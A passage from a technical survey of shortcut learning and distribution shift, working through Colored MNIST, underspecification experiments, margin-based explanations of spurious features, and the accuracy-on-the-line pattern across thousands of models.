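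One version of the dataset uses selection to correlate colour with the label. The labels have no errors, and each digit gets a random colour. The researchers then kept most of the images whose colour matched the label and few of the others. Colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of the two training groups and in 10% of the test data, so the correlation is about as strong as in the original dataset. But the digit now determines the label, so colour adds no information and a predictor can ignore it without losing iid accuracy.

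Selection would have had a different effect if the labels had been noisy. Suppose we flip a quarter of the labels, colour the digits at random, and keep 85% of the images whose colour matches the resulting label and 15% of the rest. The resulting dataset has the same proportions as the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, so ignoring colour lowers iid accuracy by the same 10 points. We could not tell from held-out data which procedure had produced the dataset.

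Another version uses a hidden common cause, with colour depending on whether the label was flipped. In the pooled training data, images with flipped labels are mostly green and the others mostly red, with 15% exceptions. If low and high digits are equally common, colour alone does not help predict the label, but a predictor that goes by shape for red digits and reverses that answer for green ones is right 85% of the time. In the test data the exceptions rise to 90%, so the same rule is right 10% of the time. The networks that Ahuja, Wang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a test error of about 70%, so they had learned part of this rule.

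Screening features by their correlation with the label can therefore mislead in both directions. The selected dataset has a strong correlation and no conflict. In the common-cause version, colour on its own is uncorrelated with the label, but the conflict is 10 points.

### Changing the numbers

Let shape match the label with probability $s$ and colour with probability $c$, both at least one half. When they disagree, the odds that shape is right are $s(1-c)$ to $c(1-s)$, which favour shape exactly when $s>c$. The best accuracy on $P$ is therefore the larger of $s$ and $c$, and ignoring colour lowers it by $c-s$ when $c>s$ and by zero otherwise. The last column of the table gives the increase in log loss from ignoring colour.

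| Shape matches | Colour matches in training | Best accuracy on $P$ | Best accuracy without colour | Extra log loss without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 85% | 75% | 0.30 bits |
| 75% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 0.05 bits |
| 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When colour matches the label 65% of the time, the most accurate decisions follow shape alone, but colour still improves the predicted probabilities. If the shape indicates label 1, the probability of that label is 85% when colour agrees and 62% when it doesn't, whereas shape alone gives 75% in both cases. There is therefore a conflict if the metric is log loss or squared error, but not if it is accuracy.

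*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar case. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training group and 75% in the other. The best predictor on the pooled data makes the same decisions as one that ignores colour, but its loss (half the squared error, with labels coded as $-1$ and $+1$) is lower in training, at 0.15 and 0.16 in the two groups against 0.18. When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, its loss rises to 0.28, while the loss of the predictor that ignores colour stays at 0.18.

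These differences would not affect accuracy, but they might matter to users. In this example, a shape that indicates label 1 is right 90% of the time. Taking colour into account changes that to about 97% when colour agrees with shape and 72% when it disagrees. If a hospital acted only on predictions above 80%, the two predictors would lead to different decisions whenever shape and colour disagreed.

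Weak cues can also combine to override a stronger one. Suppose that shape matches the label 75% of the time and two other cues each match it 70% of the time, with all three independent given the label. Neither cue alone would change the best prediction, but the two override shape whenever they agree with each other, which raises the best accuracy on $P$ from 75% to 80.5%. If both cues matched the label only 30% of the time in deployment, the same predictor would be right 40.5% of the time. Testing features one at a time could miss this conflict.

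Without label noise, the conflict disappears because shape is always right. A predictor that follows a colour matching the label 85% of the time is then 15 points less accurate on $P$. If colour also matches the label perfectly, the task is underspecified, like the one with stars and moons. With the test pattern, the colour rule would still be right only 10% of the time.

Experiments with trained networks support the role of label noise, though the effect also involves networks fitting the wrong labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on coloured digits with different amounts of label noise. With little noise, the networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on shifted data. With enough noise, this relation reversed. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the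 geographic region was linked to the label. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, the same reversal appeared, but only among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Among models whose training stopped before that point, the two accuracies still rose together, though less clearly.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to memorisation, in which a model uses irrelevant features to fit wrong labels and then makes errors when those features shift. Early stopping can reduce this effect, but it cannot remove the 10-point gap in iid accuracy in Colored MNIST, because that gap comes from the best predictor on $P$ and not from memorisation.

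### What more data does

When the stable features are only partially informative, more training data can make deployment behaviour worse, because it brings the trained predictor closer to the best one on $P$. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this by treating learning as compression. A predictor $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe. It then costs $D(p)$ bits per example, on average, beyond what the true probabilities would need. With $N$ training examples, the ideal learner minimises

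$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

Compare a predictor that uses only stable features with a more complex one that uses everything. The learner changes to the complex one when

$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{all}})-L(p_{\text{stable}})}{D(p_{\text{stable}})-D(p_{\text{all}})}$$

The denominator is the information gap described earlier, measured here in bits of log loss. For instance, a cue that reduced log loss by 0.3 bits per example and took 3,000 extra bits to describe would offset those extra bits after 10,000 examples. If the stable features are fully informative, the denominator is zero and the change never happens.

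To test this, the researchers added a watermark to coloured digits. Each watermark was one of a set of random pixel patterns that differed between training groups, and a network that had memorised the patterns could use it to predict the label very well. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on the digit at first, then less as they began to use the watermark. Across all the set-ups, including some with a simple spurious cue, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate predictor uses a separate set of features. Real networks mixed them, so the change was gradual. In ordinary data, where many features overlap, the change would be harder to predict.

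### A regression example

The conflict does not require a feature whose meaning reverses. It can arise when a feature simply becomes noisier. Let $x$, $e$ and $n$ be independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and let

$$y = x + e, \qquad s = y + a\,n$$

The aim is to predict $y$. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is always the same. The feature $s$ is a noisy copy of $y$, where $a$ sets the amount of noise and can change between training and deployment.

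From $x$ alone, the best prediction is $x$ itself, and the squared error is the variance of $e$, which is 1. Since $s - x = e + a\,n$, adding $s$ provides a noisy measurement of the part that $x$ misses. The best linear predictor gives this measurement a weight of $1/(1+a^2)$. If $a=1$ in training, the weight is one half and the prediction is

$$\hat y = x + \tfrac12(s-x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 s$$

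The residual is $y-\hat y=\tfrac12 e-\tfrac12 n$, so the squared error on $P$ is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.5$, half what it would be without using $s$. In deployment with $a=3$, the same predictor has a residual of $\tfrac12 e-\tfrac32 n$ and an error of $\tfrac14+\tfrac94=2.5$, while a predictor that ignored $s$ would still have an error of 1.

| Value of $a$ in deployment | Error using $x$ only | Error of the predictor trained at $a=1$ | Error after refitting to this $a$ |
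|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Even at $a=3$, $s$ is informative about $y$, and a refitted model would give it a weight of one tenth. The harm comes from keeping a weight that was right for the training data. In general, a predictor trained at noise level $a$ and used at level $b$ does worse than $x$ alone only if $b^2 > 1+2a^2$. The predictor therefore still does better than $x$ alone after a small increase in noise, and its advantage grows if the noise decreases.

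Arjovsky and colleagues use nearly the same example, but change the variance of $x$ and $e$ between training groups. When that variance is $\sigma^2$ and $s$ has noise of variance 1, the best predictor's weight on $s$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. For their training values of 10 and 20, it is 0.91 and 0.95. The less precisely the stable feature predicts the label, the more the best predictor relies on $s$. They also require good behaviour under any change to $s$, such as fixing it at one million. Any predictor with some weight on $s$ can then have unlimited error, so only the one that ignores $s$ meets the requirement. A user who expected $a$ to stay below 1.73 would conclude from the same equations that it is better to use $s$.

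### The theorem of Teney and colleagues

Teney and colleagues state a theorem for the general case. The label is a fixed linear combination of stable features plus noise. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ that differs between training and shifted data. The regression above is the smallest case, with $\alpha=1$ in training and $\alpha=3$ in deployment. According to the theorem, adding a spurious feature to the model lowers the loss on iid data and raises it on shifted data, if $\alpha$ changes enough.

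The formulas printed with the theorem misstate this. In the iid line, the left side is the new loss minus the old one and the right side is the old loss minus the new one, so the two sides have opposite signs. The proof in the appendix has the right order. The line for shifted data also reverses the terms, and it uses weights refitted to the shifted data. Refitting with an extra feature cannot increase the error, and in the example it reduces the error from 1 to 0.9. Users would experience the loss from keeping the training weights, which rises from 1 to 2.5. The appendix defines the shifted loss this way and splits it into the error after refitting (0.9) and the extra error from keeping the old weights (1.6).

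The rest of the proof is less secure. It uses a borrowed formula for the extra error that is exact if the features' covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors in training and deployment. They don't in the regression example, where the formula gives about 2.2 instead of 1.6. The theorem's condition also depends only on the size of the change in $\alpha^2$, but the direction matters too. If $\alpha$ falls from 3 in training to 1 in deployment, adding the spurious feature reduces the deployment error from 1 to 0.82. For this one-feature case, the direct calculation supports a narrower claim, that the spurious feature always lowers the error on $P$ and raises the error in deployment once its noise variance there exceeds $1+2a^2$.

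## Why do models fail in deployment when test accuracy did not require it?

Many models rely on spurious associations even when the stable features are fully informative and a model could ignore the rest without losing iid accuracy. Sometimes another training run would have avoided this shortcut, but in other cases the training method leads to it every time.

### Retraining with a new random seed

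D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by training the same model several times and changing something that should not matter, usually the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. They confirm that the models have nearly the same iid accuracy, then run stress tests on each one. If the stress-test results differ widely, iid accuracy did not determine the behaviour that the tests measure.

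A spread in stress-test results can have other explanations, so the researchers check for them. They compare its size with the spread in iid accuracy, or with the differences between competing model designs. To check that their tolerance is not too wide, they compute the rank correlation between iid and stress-test results. They also test whether sampling noise could have produced the spread, which is a particular risk with small groups. For example, ten models that classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy on skin types II and IV than on the whole test set. When the researchers shuffled the skin types among the test images, variation as large as that for type II appeared 29% of the time, compared with 3% for type IV, so only the type IV result gives much reason to think that the models really differ.

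### An epidemic and a genetic score

Underspecification does not need a neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $r=\beta-1/D$. The early case counts determine $r$, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

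Suppose that $r=0.1$ per day. At the start, each infected person infects $R_0=\beta D=1+rD$ others, and the share of the population infected at the peak is $1-(1+\ln R_0)/R_0$. Three very different epidemics then fit the same early data:

| Days infectious ($D$) | Transmission rate ($\beta$) | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 30% |

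Held-out case counts from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$, and two equally good fits could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. They had generated the data from the model itself, so the true parameters were among the possible solutions and fitted perfectly. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using outside information, such as how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet.

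A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the contributions of many genetic variants. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. The choice makes little difference to accuracy in the population that supplied the data, but a variant that accompanies the causal one there may not accompany it elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, choosing different variants each time. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British group, but no better on the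 other.

They also proved a version of this for a simple neural network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same iid error in the limit of very large networks and datasets, but a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the error of one and barely affect the other. Every such network is vulnerable to some shift, and its random weights determine which shift that is.

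### Fifty image classifiers

For a larger test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, plus or minus 0.11 points. The researchers stress-tested the copies on the most heavily corrupted versions of those images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows objects in varied settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first been trained on another 300 million images. In the table, the figures in brackets are standard deviations across copies, in percentage points.

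| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones, and accuracy on clean images did not predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

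However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. If the results follow a bell curve, even the best of 50 copies would score about 25% on pixelated images, roughly 50 points below its accuracy on clean ones. High accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require this loss, since BiT is better on both kinds of image. But BiT is also a larger model trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone could do.

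### Predicting kidney injury

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same protocol to hospital records, which contain a plausible spurious cue. They studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of recurrent network and five seeds for each. On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a normalised measure of how well they found the rare cases without raising false alarms.

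Doctors order routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests at other times for patients who worry them. The timing and choice of tests are therefore related to a patient's risk, but this pattern depends on how a hospital works and may change. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more between models. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds also changed their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. Language models trained from different seeds vary in a similar way.

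### When every seed fails alike

Changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set, as D'Amour and colleagues stress. With some models, it has no effect on the result. If a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss converges to the same weight direction from any starting weights. A thousand seeds would then produce the same classifier, and if it used a shortcut, every copy would fail, whether or not accuracy on $P$ required the shortcut.

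Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why models rely on spurious features even in tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks the stable features determine the label completely, and their distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes two values in training, such as a grass or sand background, and is independent of the stable features among examples with the same label. The model also receives the two kinds of feature separately, so it does not have to disentangle them. It could ignore the background without losing any iid accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the remaining failures to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

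### Geometric skew

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. If the labels are $-1$ and $+1$, the margin of an example is this total times the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. With enough training, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

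Take the cows and camels again, with one number for shape and one for background. Shape is positive for cows and negative for camels, with a size of 1 in clear pictures and 0.2 in poor ones. Background is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Pictures on the usual ground are so common that the training set includes poor ones. The few pictures on unusual ground happen to be clear. If $w$ is the weight on shape and $s$ the weight on background, the max-margin classifier minimises $w^2+s^2$ subject to

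$$0.2\,w + s \ge 1 \quad\text{(poor picture, usual ground)}$$

$$w - s \ge 1 \quad\text{(clear picture, unusual ground)}$$

A shape-only classifier would need $w=5$ for the poor pictures, giving a sum of squares of 25. The solution, $w=5/3$ and $s=2/3$, has a sum of only 3.2 and classifies every training picture correctly. But for a poor picture of a cow on sand, the total is $0.2\times 5/3-2/3=-1/3$, so it classifies the cow as a camel. The shape-only classifier would have classified it correctly. This mistake barely lowers iid accuracy because poor pictures on unusual ground are rare in $P$.

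Real data have many more dimensions, but the reason is similar. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more digits or photographs, which they suspect is because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the whole training set using only stable features, and $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ the size needed to fit only the minority that breaks the association. A classifier can save most of the difference by using the background for the majority and the stable features for the rest. With the background coded as $\pm1$, its weight satisfies

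$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1$$

If the minority needs only one hundredth of the weight, $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If the two sizes are nearly equal, the upper limit is close to zero, so the model relies very little on the background.

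The effect also seems to occur in deep networks. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a less visible association between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

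### Statistical skew

Now suppose that every picture is clear, so shape is always $+1$ or $-1$. The constraints become $w+s\ge1$ and $w-s\ge1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w=1$ and $s=0$. There is no geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent approaches this classifier so slowly that in practice training stops long before reaching it.

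The calculation is short if we use the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one. Let a share $p$ of the animals stand on their usual ground. The average loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(w+s)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w-s)}$$

If both weights start at zero and change continuously, gradient descent gives, at time $t$,

$$w+s=\ln(1+2pt), \qquad w-s=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the majority dominates and the background weight grows at rate $2p-1$. Later, the minority's larger loss per example offsets the majority's greater number. The background weight then levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.1 when $p=0.9$, and never returns to zero. Its relative influence shrinks only because the shape weight keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$. For $p=0.9$, the ratio of background weight to shape weight, $s/w$, is 0.46 at $t=10$, 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ and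 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ in all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and that a stronger spurious correlation makes it larger. The leftover weight causes no errors when all the pictures are clear, because $w$ remains larger than $s$, but it does cause errors when the pictures in deployment have fainter shapes or more extreme backgrounds.

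One experiment isolated the effect of statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of each training image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. The matching copies were then repeated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition does not change which classifier has the largest margin, so it adds statistical skew without geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, for both digits and small photographs. Linear models with neither skew do not fail on the easy tasks, but real tasks do not meet the conditions of those tasks, so failures there may have other causes.

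### Memorising the exceptions

A model may rely on a shortcut even when a stable feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear classifier 300 input numbers. One was the label itself, which served as the stable feature. Another was a shortcut, with values ten times as large, that matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the shifted test examples. The other 298 were random noise. There were 1,000 training examples, so the failure did not depend on having more weights than data. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier was 100% accurate in training but less than 40% accurate on the shifted test, although a positive weight on the stable feature alone would have classified every example correctly in both.

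The shortcut's values were large, so the classifier needed only a small weight on it to fit most examples. It memorised the remaining 100 or so exceptions from their noise. Adding one example's noise (times its label) to the weights raises that example's margin by about 298, but changes any other example's margin by only about $\sqrt{298}\approx17$, up or down at random. With enough noise features, a classifier can therefore fit the exceptions without disturbing the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when there are few enough exceptions, enough noise features and large enough shortcut values.

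On new data, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut held and about 30% of the time when it didn't. This implies an iid accuracy of roughly 84%, compared with 100% for the stable rule. The failure comes from the training method alone. Held-out data from $P$ would have exposed it, so it is not structural or, strictly, a case of underspecification.

Puli and colleagues identify the cross-entropy loss (log loss) as the cause. It keeps falling as margins grow, so it can be low even when margins are very unequal. A classifier that used only the stable feature would give every example the same margin. In the linear task, with fewer weights than examples, only such a classifier can do so. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size. They measured accuracy in the worst-off group, with each group defined by a label and a value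 of the shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut | Cross-entropy | Four alternative losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or waterbird (Waterbirds) | Background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a demographic group | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and on CelebA the cross-entropy result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. But all four losses did better on all three tasks, which suggests that part of the original failure came from the loss, not the data.

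### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong labels are exceptions too, and a model that fits every training label has to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues use this to explain why higher iid accuracy can go with lower deployment accuracy among models that fit noisy data exactly. In their simulation, one feature out of 300 determines the correct label, the other 299 are irrelevant, and 20% of the training labels are wrong at random. Ignoring the irrelevant features would not lower accuracy on $P$, so there is no true conflict between the two accuracies, but the classifier has to use those features to fit the wrong labels. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, so the classifier gives weight to more irrelevant features. As the researchers added data, iid accuracy rose and deployment accuracy fell, whereas both rose when there were no wrong labels.

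Irrelevant features do harm when they shift in deployment. Suppose the classifier gives $m$ of them a weight of size $\tau$, and deployment moves each one against its weight by $\gamma$ on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier's total then changes by $-m\tau\gamma$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $\tau\sigma\sqrt m$. For $\tau=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, 25 features lower the total by about $1.25\pm0.5$, and 100 lower it by $5\pm1$. A correct answer with a total of 3 is safe with 25 features but almost certainly lost with 100. The effect is weaker if the shift does not go against the weights.

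In this simulation, a classifier that used only the relevant feature would beat all the others on both iid and deployment accuracy, so a downward slope between the two does not prove a structural failure.

Wrong labels can also make a shortcut cheaper to learn, as Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show for linear models with more weights than examples. Let the shortcut match the correct label in a share $q$ of $n$ examples, and let a share $\eta$ of the labels be wrong. A model that relies on the stable features must memorise the $n\eta$ wrong labels. A model that relies on the shortcut must memorise every example whose recorded label disagrees with it, which is $n[(1-q)(1-\eta)+q\eta]$. The shortcut therefore requires

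$$n(1-q)(1-2\eta)$$

more memorised examples. With 1,000 examples and $q=0.9$, that is 100 when all the labels are correct and 50 when a quarter are wrong. If the shortcut is otherwise simpler to fit, wrong labels can tip the balance towards it.

In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data reduced the errors, contrary to what Sanyal and colleagues found, because under the formula the shortcut's disadvantage grows with $n$. The studies also model different shifts. Qiao and Low change how often the shortcut holds and leave the irrelevant features alone, while Sanyal and colleagues shift the irrelevant features. The results of both studies may not fully carry over to practice. On real benchmarks with added label noise, Qiao and Low found no clear advantage for training methods that resist such noise, and they suspect that this kind of failure is milder in real data.

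### The learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can determine whether a network relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on tasks in which the stable feature determines the label and a simpler spurious feature usually agrees with it. Most of the networks trained until they fitted every training example. The researchers then tested the networks on data without the spurious association (for CelebA, on the group with the lowest accuracy). Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, until they were so large that training broke down. The table shows the range of accuracy across learning rates.

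| Task | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits, with the brighter one as the shortcut | ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Two digits, with the brighter one as the shortcut | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

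Unlike in the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, all the labels here are correct, and colour conflicts with the digit in only 2.5% of the training images. An iid test would barely reveal the problem. If the ResNet-18 networks made mistakes only on conflicting images, and about 90% of the test images were conflicting, their 23-point difference would shrink to about 0.6 points on held-out data from $P$.

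Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps work by making the network confidently wrong. Networks learn the simple feature early and at first misclassify the exceptions. Large steps also make the network's outputs grow quickly. With log loss, the loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to the size of the output, while the loss on a right answer shrinks exponentially. Suppose the output has size $k$, in the right direction for ordinary examples and in the wrong direction for exceptions. If 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they account for 10% of the loss when $k=1$ and 95% when $k=5$. The next updates mostly correct the exceptions, which reduces the network's reliance on the simple feature. In the experiments, networks whose exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of the loss were more accurate on the unbiased test. This is a correlation, and the researchers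 do not consider their explanation complete.

Puli and colleagues had also found that the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They thought large values helped by keeping margins similar across groups. Barsbey and colleagues dispute this, because in both digit tasks the average losses of ordinary examples and exceptions were closer together at the small learning rate. The difference was tiny for coloured digits but very large for the two-digit task. It is therefore unsettled why large learning rates help, though the improvement appears across many networks and tasks.

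### Telling the two failures apart

At least one copy must meet the requirement before a spread across seeds can show that test accuracy did not force the failure. If users had needed 60% accuracy on pixelated images, for example, the spread among the ResNet-50 copies would not have shown that any such model could reach it. If every copy fails, the cause may be a conflict between test accuracy and the required behaviour, but it may also be one of the skews, the loss function or a small learning rate.

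The decisive check is whether some predictor behaves as required without losing iid accuracy. The most direct way to look for one is to remove the suspect feature and retrain, as a developer could with the ink marks. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without timestamps, and it did equally well on held-out data. Accuracy on $P$ therefore did not require the model to use the time of day. The experiment did not cover the other suspect cue, the choice of blood tests.

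Developers often can't delete a feature, such as the background of a photograph, but they can break its link with the label by adding or reweighting examples. They can also change things that a new seed doesn't, including the learning rate, the loss and the model's design. After each change, they should rerun the stress test and measure iid accuracy on held-out data from the original $P$. Testing the models from before and after the change on the same examples makes a small drop in accuracy easier to detect. If only one of the two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 examples and $d=4\%$, this is 0.2 points, so a drop of half a point would probably show up. The best result of many attempts is partly luck, so developers should run a fresh stress test on the model they choose.

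Even after a successful search, we can measure the gap in iid accuracy only against the best predictor found so far. Someone may later find a more accurate predictor that uses the spurious feature, which would widen the gap, as adding the mixed rule for cows and camels did.

An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the predictors that the chosen training methods tend to produce. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, 50,000 passes did not find a solution that needed just one weight. A developer who trained ResNet-50 on the two-digit task only at an unsuitable learning rate might have seen 42% accuracy and blamed the data, when another learning rate would have given 95.7%. A failed search is stronger evidence when the methods are more varied, but the best evidence for a conflict is knowledge of how the labels were produced. For Arjovsky and colleagues' version of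 the coloured digits, that knowledge alone shows that any predictor that ignores colour loses some iid accuracy.

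## How often does higher test accuracy come with lower deployment accuracy?

Knowing how the labels arose can establish a conflict in one dataset, but not how common conflicts are. To measure that, researchers have tested many models on held-out data from $P$ and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. If high iid accuracy usually depended on associations that fail elsewhere, the models with the best iid accuracy would often do worst on the shifted data. The first large comparison found nearly the opposite, and researchers have since disagreed mostly about which models and images to include.

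### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They trained each model on one dataset, then measured its accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset and on shifted data with the same kinds of label. For many pairs of datasets, plotting the two accuracies against each other placed the models close to a single rising line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

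The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, which spreads out the accuracies crowded near 100%. Suppose that shifted accuracy is always half a unit lower on this scale. A model with 84.1% iid accuracy then has 69.1% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% has 93.3%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 4, even though it is constant on the probit scale.

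The table shows selected results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
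| ImageNet | The repeat collection by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit is poor in the last row but very close in most of the others. Where the researchers checked, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. For shifts like these, a developer can pick the model with the best iid accuracy and expect it to be about the best in deployment too. That model may still not be good enough, because a model on the line can lose many points of accuracy on the shifted data.

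Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines arise. Let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $+1$, and let the input be normally distributed around $\mu y$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. In deployment, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

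$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

With $d$ input dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers fall on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. When a spurious association reverses, $\Delta$ points against a feature that the classifiers use, and those with the most weight on it fall furthest below the line.

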